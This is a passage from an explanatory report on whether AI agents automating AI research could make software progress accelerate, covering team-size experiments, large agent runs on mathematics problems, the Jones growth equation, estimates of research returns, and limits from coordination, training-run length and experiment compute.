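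| Wu and colleagues | Eight web applications | 1 to 32 | Total tokens rose with team size | Other team sizes | Fewest tokens per agent at about eight |
| Tan and colleagues | Puzzles, chip program, model training | 4 | Same money, $20 or $40 | One agent | Better on three tasks of four, then stalled |
| Gao and colleagues | Biology and model training | 2 to 14, usually 9 | Same experiments, more tokens | One agent | Often better, but 14 never the best size |
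| Zhou and colleagues, *AREAL-RSI* | GPU programs and AI research | 4 in the test of sharing | Mostly 1 or 2 hours per agent | One agent for 1 or 2 hours | Better on all six measures |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Training a strong model with a weak one | 9 | 5 days | Two people for 7 days | 97% of the gap, against 23% |
| Xiao and colleagues | Robot skills | 1, 4 and 8 | One robot per agent | One agent and robot | A little over twice as fast with eight |
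| Zhou and colleagues, *Athanor* | Training a raw model | 4 | $11,800 | The maker's own version | About level |

### Thousands of agents on mathematics

AI companies have used far larger teams of agents in mathematics. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes two examples. In the first, a member of Anthropic's staff with no mathematical training asked an unreleased Claude model to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that certain points, called the zeros of the zeta function, all lie on one line. The model came up with more than 600 ideas, directed about 60 subagents and wrote about 31 million tokens. It did not prove the hypothesis, but it proved that more than 66% of the zeros lie on the line, up from about 42% in the best earlier result.

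The second run was OpenAI's attempt on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. About ten thousand agents worked for 88 hours, produced about 130 billion tokens, and proved that a solution can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. If all the agents ran throughout, this was about a century of work for one agent. By an outside estimate, the run would have cost a customer several million to ten million dollars and cost OpenAI around one million.

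OpenAI later said the same model had resolved more than 100 other open problems across most areas of mathematics, but the company had not published the results when Gusev and Bernal Neira wrote. Separate problems are easy to split among copies of the model, so twice as many copies could attempt twice as many problems in the same time.

Mathematics suits parallel search because a computer can check a formal proof. A company can therefore run thousands of agents even if most of their work produces nothing useful. The Navier–Stokes run also shows that a team of ten thousand agents can reach a result. This was far from obvious from experiments in which fourteen agents did worse than two.

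However, these runs do not measure the returns to team size. To measure them, OpenAI would need to give the same model the same problem with, say, 100 and 1,000 agents. A hundred agents might have found the proof in a few weeks, or in the same 88 hours, or never. The runs on the zeta function and on Navier–Stokes cannot replace this test because they used different models on different problems. There is also a selection effect, since a company is more likely to announce a successful run than a failed one.

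A smaller project came close to the same result. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge worked for about a year with Claude and Codex and proved that similar breakdowns occur in two related systems of fluid equations. They posted their proofs the day before OpenAI's announcement. They had expert knowledge and much more time, so the comparison doesn't show how much ten thousand agents contribute either, but it suggests that a result like this could be reached without a huge team.

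### When checking takes longer than finding

Gusev and Bernal Neira of Purdue University also ran their own experiment. They gave groups of ordinary coding agents a topic or a whole field, access to papers and computing tools, and an instruction to make useful progress and not stop. They supplied no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had written a large body of notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science.

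Although a fresh agent reviewed every result, the two researchers could not keep up with checking them and estimate that a full review would take them months. They found no major scientific error in the part they checked, but they do not know how much of the rest is correct or new.

Adding agents does not produce more usable results when people are already reviewing as many as they can. Suppose agents produce 50 results a week and people can review five. Doubling the number of agents raises production to 100, but people still review only five, so the returns exponent on reviewed results is zero. The extra agents help only if they can take over some of the reviewing or pick out the five results most worth reading.

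Computer-checked proofs remove much of this work in mathematics. OpenAI needed only 17 more hours to write the Navier–Stokes proof in a form that a computer could check. But mathematicians had not finished reviewing the 166-page report when Gusev and Bernal Neira wrote about it later that month. The reviewers also had to confirm that the formal statement means what people take it to mean, which the software cannot do.

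Many results also lack a formal proof. A computer has checked some of the Purdue agents' results step by step, but someone still has to decide whether the others are correct.

Results in AI research are more often checked by an automatic score than by a proof, and scores are noisy. The more programs or models a team tries, the more likely it is that the highest score is partly luck. The agents in the Athanor project noticed this and retested 23 of their best models. For 19 of them, the first score was higher than the average of the later ones, and across all 23 it was higher by an average of 0.4 points. The error was small, but finding it took extra testing, and evaluation used 22% of the available GPU time. This kind of checking uses compute instead of people, so a developer can buy more of it.

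In everyday use, checking reduces the gain from AI but doesn't cancel it. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey of 637 scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. Of the scientists who work faster with AI, 46% lose over a quarter of that gain to checking its output. A laboratory that relies on thousands of agents would have to lose much less, and it would probably need agents to do most of the reviewing. How well this works depends on how often a fresh copy misses the mistakes of the copy that did the work. Researchers could measure this using the Purdue agents' output, all of which Gusev and Bernal Neira have released unedited, including the parts that nobody has checked.

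## The condition under which automated AI research accelerates

If AI systems could do all of a developer's research, including the checking, each improvement to the software would let the same chips run more AI researchers. But researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so each one would take more work than the last. Progress accelerates only if the workforce grows faster than the amount of work each improvement takes.

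*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, illustrates this with imaginary AI researchers who each write one paper a month. (Forethought uses "software intelligence explosion" to mean an acceleration that needs no extra chips.) At first there is one AI researcher, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can therefore run two researchers, and after the next doubling they can run four. If the next two doublings take 6 and 18 papers, they last 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows down. If they take only 3 and 4.5 papers, they last 1.5 and about 1.1 months, so progress speeds up.

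Improvements get harder to find in both cases. Each doubling also doubles the number of researchers, so progress accelerates if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the last, and slows if it takes more.

### The growth equation

The usual way to write this down is an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe the productivity of a whole economy. Applied to AI software, it is

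d*A*/d*t* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

Here *A* is software efficiency, *L* is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ is the parallel penalty. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because they duplicate and obstruct each other's work. The difficulty exponent β is easier to understand after dividing both sides by *A*, which gives the percentage growth rate:

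growth rate of *A* = δ × *L*^λ ÷ *A*^β

If β is 0.5 and the workforce stays the same, each doubling of software efficiency cuts the growth rate by 29%.

Now let AI do all the research. The amount of labour is the compute used to run AI researchers multiplied by software efficiency, so *L* = *C* × *A*. Substituting this into the first equation gives

d*A*/d*t* = δ × *C*^λ × *A*^(1+λ−β)

This has the same form as the general growth equation, d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *A*^*m*, with *m* = 1 + λ − β. If compute is fixed, growth accelerates when *m* is above 1. This happens when λ is greater than β, or equivalently when the returns to software research, *r* = λ/β, are above 1.

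If the ratio is *r*, the workforce has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*) to keep the growth rate constant while software efficiency doubles. That doubling also doubles the number of AI researchers, which is exactly enough when *r* is 1 and more than enough when *r* is higher.

Some papers use the letter *r* differently. Ord uses it for the exponent 1 + λ − β. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.3, the ratio λ/β is 2 but the exponent is only 1.3. Both are always on the same side of 1, so the threshold is the same. But a value of *r* from one paper may give badly wrong results in another paper's formula.

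### Above the threshold but slow

In this model, each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table compares two cases in which the first doubling takes six months.

| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.6, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| *r* | 1.2 | 0.75 |
| Growth in labour needed to keep up the pace, per doubling | 1.8 times | 2.5 times |
| Second doubling | 5.6 months | 6.9 months |
| Tenth doubling | 3.2 months | 21 months |
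| Time to a thousandfold improvement | 45 months | 121 months |
| Vertical asymptote | after about 90 months | none |

In the first case, growth accelerates gently, with each doubling taking about 7% less time than the last. A thousandfold improvement takes 45 months, compared with 60 under steady exponential growth. The difference could be easy to miss after only the first two doublings.

Progress can therefore be slow even when *r* is above 1. Its speed also depends on how long the first doubling takes and on the sizes of λ and β, not only their ratio. If the first doubling takes one month instead of six, the asymptote is 15 months away instead of 90. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.25, *r* is still 1.2, but with a first doubling of six months the asymptote is about 176 months away.

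Progress can be fast even when *r* is below 1. In an example from Forethought, the first doubling takes a month and *r* is 0.7. Each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year.

### Estimating r from past growth

Researchers can estimate *r* before AI does all the research by looking at how human researchers have improved software. If software efficiency has grown at a steady percentage rate while the research workforce has also grown steadily, rising difficulty must have exactly cancelled out the growing workforce. In that case:

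*r* = growth rate of software efficiency ÷ growth rate of research input

In other words, *r* is the number of times software efficiency doubles while research input doubles once.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) apply this method to the whole American economy in *Estimating Idea Production*. Between 1948 and 2014, productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research input by 5.15%, so *r* was about 0.27. If AI research had returns this low, full automation would abruptly speed up progress, which would then slow down.

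The same data are almost no help in estimating λ and β separately, because research input and productivity rose so closely together. Erdil and colleagues estimate that 67 years of data are worth only about three independent observations for this purpose. Since the speed of an acceleration depends on both exponents, even a good estimate of *r* would leave the speed uncertain.

Software seems to have higher returns than the economy as a whole. The best data come from Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers record how many tests they run on proposed changes and how much each new version improves. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of the 2024 paper, estimates *r* for Stockfish at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value is probably below 1 but could be above it.

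| Field | Measure of research input | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|---|
| American economy | Research spending, adjusted for wages | 0.25 to 0.32 |
| Stockfish | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 |
| Linear programming | Authors of relevant papers | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | Authors of relevant papers | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | Authors of relevant papers | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | Authors of relevant papers | 3.5 |

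The last four estimates are much weaker than the one for chess. For each of these fields, the researchers had only an average rate of improvement over several years, and none of the results is significantly above 1. The range for computer vision is 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI also warns that the growth equation requires the compute needed to run a model, while the vision figure measures the compute needed to train one and the reinforcement-learning figure measures the data needed to train one.

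*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent estimate. Its authors include the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. They rely on work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who in 2025 found central values of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI. Chan and colleagues calculate that if *r* stayed at these levels and nothing else held research back, full automation would make progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

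That calculation depends on more than *r*. With λ at 0.6 and a first doubling of six months, the same tenfold increase would take about 81 months if *r* were 1.2 and about 30 months if it were 1.9. For the increase to take 18 months, the first doubling would have to be faster or the parallel penalty smaller.

### Forethought's forecast

Forethought's first paper, published in March 2025, started from the estimate for computer vision and raised it because training efficiency is only one source of progress. Developers also improve models after the main training and give them new capabilities. The raised best guess for *r* was 1 to 4. But some past progress probably came from researchers having more compute for experiments every year, so Forethought lowered its guess to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed amount of hardware.

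Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), published that August, puts a number on each step.

| Step | Estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate, from computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Developers improve models after the main training | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware to design new methods for | 1.7 |
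| Returns get worse before AI can do all the research | 1.2 |

The final range is 0.4 to 3.6. The central estimate of 1.2 is only just above the threshold, and it depends on several judgements that could easily have been different. In the second row, for example, Forethought doubles the estimate because it thinks a doubling of training efficiency is worth about two doublings in the number of copies. It based this on small machine-learning experiments, which suggested 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggested 2.5, and it trusted the experiments more. Using 1.7 with the other steps unchanged lowers the final figure to about 1.

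To get this *r*, Forethought also multiplies λ/β by labour's share of research input, which it assumes is half, with experiment compute making up the other half. At its central values of 0.6 for λ and 0.25 for β, λ/β is 2.4 and *r* is 1.2.

The forecast also needs a starting speed. Forethought imagines replacing every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast. In its formula, having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 2.8 times as fast, and making them think 30 times as fast multiplies this by 5.5, for a total of about 15. The gain from numbers is smaller because of the parallel penalty. Five AI researchers were surveyed about the same scenario, and their answers imply that software progress would become 10 or 28 times as fast, depending on how the question was asked. Forethought chose a lower central value of 8, with a range of 2 to 32,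 partly because less capable AI would already have found the easier improvements.

Software can't improve forever on the same chips. Forethought guesses that the limit lies 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the first AI able to do all the research. The first 2 to 6 of these would bring AI training to the efficiency of human learning. The rest would come from surpassing that efficiency, which is limited because people spend little of their lives studying material relevant to their work and can't copy knowledge between brains. Forethought calls this a massive remaining uncertainty. In its simulations, *r* falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero at the limit.

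Forethought then ran many simulations with values drawn from these ranges. It concludes that there is about a 60% chance that AI would make more than three years' worth of progress within one year, and about a 20% chance that it would make more than ten. About three years passed between GPT-2 and the first version of ChatGPT. These figures refer to overall AI progress. Forethought attributes half of that progress to software, so making three years' worth of progress through software alone would take six years' worth of software improvements.

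Most of this comes from the initial jump, at least at the central values. Forethought assumes that software has recently doubled every three months, so an eightfold speed-up shortens the doubling time to about 11 days. If the pace then stayed the same for a year, software would double 32 times. That is eight years of software improvements at the old rate, or four years of overall progress, which already exceeds the forecast of three years of progress in one. The feedback adds little because each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the last, and *r* drops below 1 after a sixth of the distance to the limit. So the three-year forecast mainly requires a large initial speed-up that doesn't fade quickly. The forecast of ten years of progress in one requires either a much larger initial jump or a strong and lasting acceleration.

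Forethought has little confidence in the specific numbers and describes its model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation. It is cautious to assume, as the model does, that developers add no compute after full automation, since they would probably be buying more. The assumption that humans never pause the research to check what the AI systems are doing is less cautious.

### How much the past can tell

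The first problem is deciding which researchers to count. A study of chess programs could count only the people working on the best ones, or everyone working on game-playing programs. In a young field, the narrow count usually grows faster, which makes *r* look lower. Ho and Whitfill's figure for language models uses the number of papers on language processing, but language models also borrow ideas from other fields, such as computer vision. Erdil and colleagues found that even the American data, which cover more than six decades, provide only weak evidence that the number of researchers affected productivity at all.

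Software efficiency is just as hard to measure. Epoch AI estimated that the training efficiency of image-recognition systems doubled every 9 months. OpenAI measured progress towards a fixed level of performance and found a doubling time of 16 months. With the same count of researchers, using OpenAI's figure instead of Epoch's would lower *r* for computer vision from 1.4 to about 0.8.

Better data on people would not show whether copies of an AI system behave like people. The difficulty exponent β depends mostly on the subject, but λ also depends on who is doing the research. Later hires may be less able than earlier ones, whereas additional copies are just as able but tend to have the same ideas.

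A difference in λ between people and AI copies could determine whether progress accelerates. Suppose λ is 0.6 for people and β is 0.5, so *r* is 1.2. If λ were only 0.4 for copies, *r* would be 0.8 and progress would slow down. If it were 0.8, *r* would be 1.6. The experiments with small teams of agents gave rough returns exponents of 0.4 to 0.5 in two cases. These are poor estimates of λ for a whole research field, because the experiments used at most eight agents and measured the gain on a single task, but they give no reason to assume that copies do better than people.

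Applying the model to automated research also means extrapolating far beyond the data. Jones designed his equation for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year. Chan and colleagues note that after full automation, even today's rate of efficiency gains would make the AI workforce 100 times as large within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. A λ of 0.6 might be accurate for a workforce that doubles in a decade but much too high for one that doubles in a month, because researchers would not have time to read the latest results. The equation also sets no limit on how many researchers can be useful at once, so it implies that progress could be arbitrarily fast with enough of them.

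### The case for experiments

Ho and Whitfill think that further modelling of the same data would add little. To show how much depends on the method, they estimated *r* for language models a second time, using figures from OpenAI for 2022 to 2025 instead of paper counts. The company's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the software efficiency of language models improved about threefold. If compute makes up two thirds of research input, *r* comes out at a little under 1.

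That figure does not account for fixed compute. If compute stops growing and only labour, which makes up a third of the input, still increases, the effective value is about a third as large, or roughly 0.3. The same adjustment would lower their estimates from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6. All of these values are below the threshold. The adjustment depends on how well extra labour can substitute for scarce experiment compute, which past data do not settle.

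Ho and Whitfill therefore propose experiments in which a developer gives randomly chosen researchers different compute budgets and compares how much they improve the software. The developer could also test whether methods found in small training runs still help in large ones, and measure how much past progress came from better data instead of better algorithms. These tests would directly address the weakest assumptions, but few organisations can afford to repeat them at the scale of the largest models. Experiments with human researchers also would not measure λ for AI copies, which would need a separate test with AI agents.

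AI companies already have some of the necessary information. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring developers to report it, including how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research.

### More labour or more intelligence

In the simplest form of the growth equation, *A* is only the efficiency with which a developer can run AI researchers of a fixed ability, so the workforce grows in number but not in intelligence. Ord therefore calls the result a "labour explosion". He considers it something of a lower bound on what could happen, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent, and presumably would whenever that helped more.

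The model therefore tends to underestimate acceleration, provided the rest of the equation is right. Real progress could be slower than the model suggests if λ is much lower for copies than for people, or if research runs short of something other than labour. Adding intelligence to the model could also raise or lower the estimate of *r*. A cleverer researcher may be worth many ordinary ones, which would raise *r*, but intelligence may have grown more slowly than efficiency in the past, which would lower it.

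Forethought accounts for gains in intelligence by converting each one into the number of extra AI copies that would speed up research equally. This conversion raised its estimate from 1.4 to 2.8 and is one of the most speculative steps in the calculation.

Forethought also made an estimate that counts only improvements that make AI cheaper to run, and got an *r* of about 1 to 2. But that estimate leaves out the deductions in the last three rows of the table of steps. If they apply equally to running costs, the range falls to roughly 0.3 to 0.6. On these figures, research on a fixed stock of chips would probably not accelerate unless AI copies also became better researchers as well as cheaper to run.

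## Steps that more copies cannot shorten

In the growth equation, research can go at any speed if there are enough researchers. With λ at 0.6, making progress 1,000 times as fast takes 100,000 times as many researchers, and for AI copies that only requires enough compute. Trammell and Ord each question this in a paper from the summer of 2026. Trammell asks how many researchers can be useful at once, and Ord asks how long each round of improvement has to take.

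### A ceiling on useful researchers

Trammell starts from a difference between goods and ideas. A firm that doubles its workers, machines and land can always make at least twice as many goods by doing the same things twice. But if two research teams write the same paper, the second copy is worth almost nothing. Extra researchers speed up progress only if they can divide the work into different tasks, do them at the same time, and combine the results.

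Engineers who want a factory to make robots faster or more cheaply have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, and probably repeat this several times. However many of today's engineers join the project, they won't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. An accurate simulator of the production line would help, because engineers could then test many changes at once. Better robots might also rebuild the factory much faster, but someone has to develop these tools first.

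Trammell calls such tools parallelisation technology. Software that coordinates teams of agents is another example. In his model:

effective research = research inputs, or the amount that parallelisation technology can put to use, whichever is smaller

If a laboratory has a million AI researchers but its tools can only coordinate 10,000, it gets the research of 10,000, and another million would add nothing. The parallel penalty λ is milder because each extra researcher still adds something, though less than the one before. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit. If so, historical data would show little sign of the limit on coordination.

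After full automation, the outcome depends on how fast parallelisation technology improves. If it keeps up with the number of AI researchers, the standard result holds. If it improves more slowly, but still fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of research, growth still explodes, but more slowly. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

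Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, so that *r* is 1.2, and a laboratory already has more AI researchers than its tools can support. Each doubling of software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, but the number that the tools can support may grow more slowly.

| Growth in usable researchers per doubling of software | Total growth after ten doublings | Effect on the time each doubling takes |
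|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1,024 times | 7% shorter than the last |
| 1.9 times | 613 times | 4% shorter |
| 1.78 times | about 320 times | no change |
| 1.5 times | 58 times | 11% longer |

In the last row, progress slows even though *r* is above 1. Past data can therefore rule out an explosion more easily than they can predict one. If software has improved more slowly than research inputs have grown, progress on fixed compute won't explode in Trammell's model either. If it has improved faster, the outcome also depends on parallelisation technology, which hardly anyone has measured.

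### Waiting for results and working together

Researchers have to use earlier results to decide what to try next, because no number of chips would let a developer try everything at once. Trammell notes that a model with 10 trillion parameters (individual weights) has 2^(10 trillion) possible settings, even if each parameter can only be 0 or 1. Storing them all would take a structure so large that light would need vastly longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

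Some of the delay comes from steps within experiments that must run one after another, which Trammell calls serial depth. In a training run, each weight update starts from the weights the previous update produced. More chips let a developer run more experiments at once, but finishing any one of them much sooner requires faster chips or some other technical advance.

Coordination is a separate limit. A million AI researchers have to make plans that don't overlap, learn from one another's results, shift to promising directions and combine their findings. Better software could make this much easier.

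Trammell expects that AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, because they can share code and experiment logs without years of education. Replacing people with AI could therefore cause a large one-time increase in the number of researchers who can work together. In the example above, suppose this increase lets the laboratory use ten times as many AI researchers as it has. If the usable number then grows 1.5-fold each time software efficiency doubles, the laboratory reaches the limit after 8 doublings, when its software is about 250 times as efficient. If the number grows 1.78-fold, the laboratory reaches the limit only after 20 doublings, a millionfold improvement. The low end of Forethought's range for how far software can improve is also a millionfold, so in that case the limit might never matter.

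It is doubtful that present agents have made such a jump. In the AUTOSCIENTISTS experiments, teams of 14 never performed best, although they had to share a fixed number of experiments.

### How to measure the ceiling

Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for the same length of time. The problem could be to train a small language model faster, as in the NanoGPT speedrun that METR used. Researchers could then see at what group size extra agents mostly repeat work or get in each other's way, and how much that size grows with better coordination tools.

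The experiment has to separate the progress lost to parallel work from the growing difficulty of the problem. Suppose ten agents cut the training time by 10% in a day and a hundred agents cut it by 20%. The hundred may have obstructed each other, or they may have run out of easy improvements. One check would be to also run ten agents for ten days, which is the same amount of labour as a hundred agents for one day. If the ten got clearly further, the difference would be the progress lost to parallel work. The ten would need fresh starts along the way, because agents with long histories tend to stall for a separate reason.

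Trammell also suggests looking at the history of the speedrun. If its past improvements work independently, different agents could have found them at the same time. If many of them help only once earlier ones are in place, researchers probably had to find them in order.

### Why an asymptote needs ever shorter rounds

Ord looks at the time each round takes rather than the number of researchers. Growth in rounds reaches a vertical asymptote if and only if the lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite total and the system's level grows without bound.

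Each round adds a finite amount, so the level is finite after any finite number of rounds. If the round lengths add up to an infinite total, only finitely many rounds are over by any given date, so the level on that date is finite. If the level never passes some bound, it can't go to infinity. But if the lengths add up to a finite total and the level eventually passes every bound, there is a date by which infinitely many rounds are over, and the level passes any given value before that date.

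Even if each round is shorter than the last, the total time can be infinite. Suppose the first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on. The third and fourth together take more than half a year, as do the next four, the next eight, and so on, so the total is infinite. If round *n* instead takes 1/*n*^1.01 years, the lengths shrink only slightly faster, but the total is about 101 years.

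Ord uses these two schedules to show that the gain per round matters little to whether there is an asymptote. On the 1/*n* schedule, suppose each round multiplies the level *A* by 2^*A*. Starting from 1, the level rises to 2, 8, 2,048 and then a 620-digit number in a little over two years, but there is no asymptote. On the other schedule, suppose round *n* adds only 1/*n*. There is an asymptote, but after ten years the level has risen only from 1 to about 11. Whether there is an asymptote is therefore a poor guide to how fast progress would be within the lifetimes of people alive today.

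Growth that is faster than exponential but has no asymptote is a rare special case in continuous equations, but Ord shows that it is normal when improvement comes in rounds. For example, a system that improved by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second, 30% in the third and so on would be about 310 times as good after a year, and its growth would keep getting faster without ever reaching infinity.

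Doubling times can hide how long each round of improvement takes. If a three-month round makes a system 1,000 times as good, the doubling time is about nine days, but nobody gets a better system until the three months are over. Ord therefore wants AI companies to report how long their rounds take.

### Solomonoff's four years

*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) gives a simple example of rounds that shrink fast enough. As Ord retells it, AI systems take over the work of making computers faster. Whenever computers double in speed, the AI researchers running on them also think twice as fast, so they need half as long for the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third half a year, and so on. After each round, the time left until the end of year four equals the length of the round just finished, so the total approaches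 four years but never passes it.

The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that the machines could reach an asymptote without doubling in speed each time. It would be enough for the *n*th generation to be *n*² times as fast as the first, but if it were only *n* times as fast, the rounds would shrink too slowly.

Solomonoff's series soon becomes unrealistic for chips, because the twentieth doubling would take two minutes. The next table shows what happens if every round takes at least three months.

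| Time since the start | Speed with no minimum | Speed with a three-month minimum | Speed if every doubling took two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 3 years | 4 times | 4 times | 2 times |
| 3.75 years | 16 times | 16 times | 2 times |
| 4 years | infinite | 32 times | 4 times |
| 5 years | – | 512 times | 4 times |
| 6 years | – | 8,192 times | 8 times |

With a minimum of three months per round, growth settles at 16-fold a year instead of going to infinity. A thousandfold improvement takes five and a quarter years, compared with just under four without the minimum and 20 if every doubling took two years. This assumes that each round doubles the speed. If later rounds brought larger gains, growth would stay faster than exponential even with the minimum.

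Ord finds it plausible that AI progress will go through similar phases. Progress would accelerate while AI shortened the rounds, continue at a fast but steady exponential rate once the rounds could get no shorter, and level off as AI approached some limit on its abilities.

### How short a training run can be

Chan and colleagues consider training runs the most important step that more AI copies cannot shorten, since a run can take three months or more. They know of no direct evidence on how much the wait slows progress.

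If AI researchers were very fast, the training run would take up almost all of each round of research and training. Suppose a round consists of nine months of research and three months of training, and the AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people. The research then takes less than six days, but the round still takes a little over three months. By Amdahl's law, progress is less than four times as fast, and even faster thinking would add almost nothing.

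Epoch AI found in 2025 that the training time of frontier language models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It expects this growth to end around 2027, because runs longer than about nine months are probably inefficient. Chips and training methods improve during a long run, and a rival that starts later can use the better ones.

The nine months follow from a simple calculation. Suppose a run must end on a fixed date and uses the chips and methods available when it starts. Starting *T* years before the end gives more time for training, but with older technology. If technology improves at a rate *g*, then

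useful training ∝ *T* × e^(−*gT*)

The best length for a training run, *T*, is 1 ÷ *g* years, where *g* is the continuous annual growth rate of algorithms and chip price-performance combined. On Epoch AI's figures, algorithms improve about 3-fold a year and chip price-performance about 1.35-fold, or roughly 4-fold together. That makes *g* about 1.4 and the best length about 8.6 months. If automated research made algorithms improve ten times as fast, the best length would fall to about a month, which would give developers a reason to shorten their training runs.

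Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains how developers could shorten training runs. Developers normally use a doubling of training efficiency to make a more capable model, but they could instead train an equally capable one with half the compute, in half the time. Forethought roughly estimates that software efficiency has to double five times before the pace of research doubles. A sixth doubling, spent on shorter training, would make training twice as fast too. The acceleration would then take about 20% longer but still happen. In an extreme scenario where one doubling would have been enough, retraining would raise the number to two, which would slow the acceleration much more.

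On this reasoning, the minimum length of a training run matters only late in the process. Shortening runs from three months to about three days takes five halvings. By then research would be 32 times as fast, and software would have doubled 30 times, a billionfold improvement. But if runs could not get much shorter than three weeks, developers would reach the minimum after two halvings, when research was four times as fast.

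The argument also assumes that training with half the compute takes half the time. Forethought warns that retraining could slow progress much more if developers cannot spread the training over enough chips. The time saved depends on whether a new method reduces serial depth. Halving the number of weight adjustments halves the training time, but using less compute for each adjustment may not shorten it.

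Forethought also calculated a less favourable case, in which full automation arrives suddenly, before developers have shortened their training runs, and software is already improving about ten times as fast as in early 2025. The table shows the months until capability reaches infinity in this model.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
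|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

If the first training run takes 100 days, retraining makes the explosion take about three times as long. Forethought concludes that the explosion would be unlikely to finish within ten months unless training runs had already become shorter or developers could improve their models a lot without retraining.

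These figures are probably too optimistic about the last stage. The calculation can reach infinity because it assumes a model that learns continuously and improves during its training, with no separate rounds. Ord's theorem rules this out if every new system takes some minimum time to produce. The months in the table are better read as the time until progress becomes extremely fast.

### Small experiments and slow factories

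Long experiments raise the same problem on a smaller scale. A researcher who wants to know whether a training method still works after two months of training may have to train for two months. The usual alternative is to run a small experiment and extrapolate. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small training runs, and that more research might improve the extrapolations. Running an experiment in an hour instead of a week saves compute and shortens the round. But some methods that work in small models may fail in large ones, and a developer can only find that out by training a large one.

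Chip manufacture is slower still. Ord's examples of feedback loops range from seconds, for improving an agent's scaffold (the program that runs the model and gives it tools), to decades, for replacing extreme ultraviolet light as the way to print circuits on chips. Even with a better design, someone still has to build the machines and factories. AI could do the design work quickly and might eventually supply robots for the construction, but thousands of extra copies of a chip designer would still have to wait for the factory to be built. Solomonoff's series is therefore least realistic for computer hardware, the technology it described.

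Even buying existing kinds of chips takes longer at a larger scale. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the wait. OpenAI's stock of compute had been growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, the company would have had a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI thinks the longer waits would delay this to about 2035. The waits affect a developer's total stock more than the size of a single training run, since the developer can use a larger share of its chips for training.

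These delays are the main reason forecasts of a rapid explosion focus on software, where a developer can start using a better program the same day.

### Improving a model without retraining it

Developers can also avoid most of the wait for a new model to train by improving one they already have. They can train it further on selected tasks, give it better tools, or make it run more efficiently, for example by storing its weights less precisely. Forethought thinks large enough gains of this kind could make a very fast intelligence explosion possible without retraining from scratch.

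Ord doubts that the quickest of these loops can go far alone. An agent that repeatedly redesigns its own scaffold may complete a round in seconds and make some progress, but the model inside the scaffold stays the same, so the improvements probably run out soon. Further training of the same model changes more but takes longer. How much a developer could gain this way before needing a new model is unknown, and could easily determine whether the length of a full training run matters at all.

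### Where the two arguments overlap

Both arguments include serial depth. If a training run contains a million adjustments that have to happen in order, any round that includes the run must take at least as long as those adjustments. Coordination, Trammell's other limit, mainly affects how much a large workforce achieves in a round. Badly coordinated agents might go through many quick rounds and gain little from each, but even perfect coordination would not remove the wait for the training run.

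The two models can also lead to different conclusions. Trammell's model treats improvement as continuous, so it still allows a vertical asymptote if parallelisation technology keeps up with the number of researchers. A minimum round length rules out the asymptote however well the agents work together. It does allow growth to stay faster than exponential if the gains per round keep rising, whereas a low enough ceiling on useful researchers would prevent such growth.

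Trammell does not claim that his limit will necessarily delay an explosion, and he expects automated research to speed up innovation greatly either way. Ord adds that even a one-off tenfold speed-up could make progress dangerously fast.

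## Whether computing power for experiments limits the gains

Even with very short training runs, AI researchers would need chips to test their ideas, because they can seldom tell by thought alone whether a new training method will work. A larger workforce has more ideas, but it can't run more experiments of the same size on the same chips.

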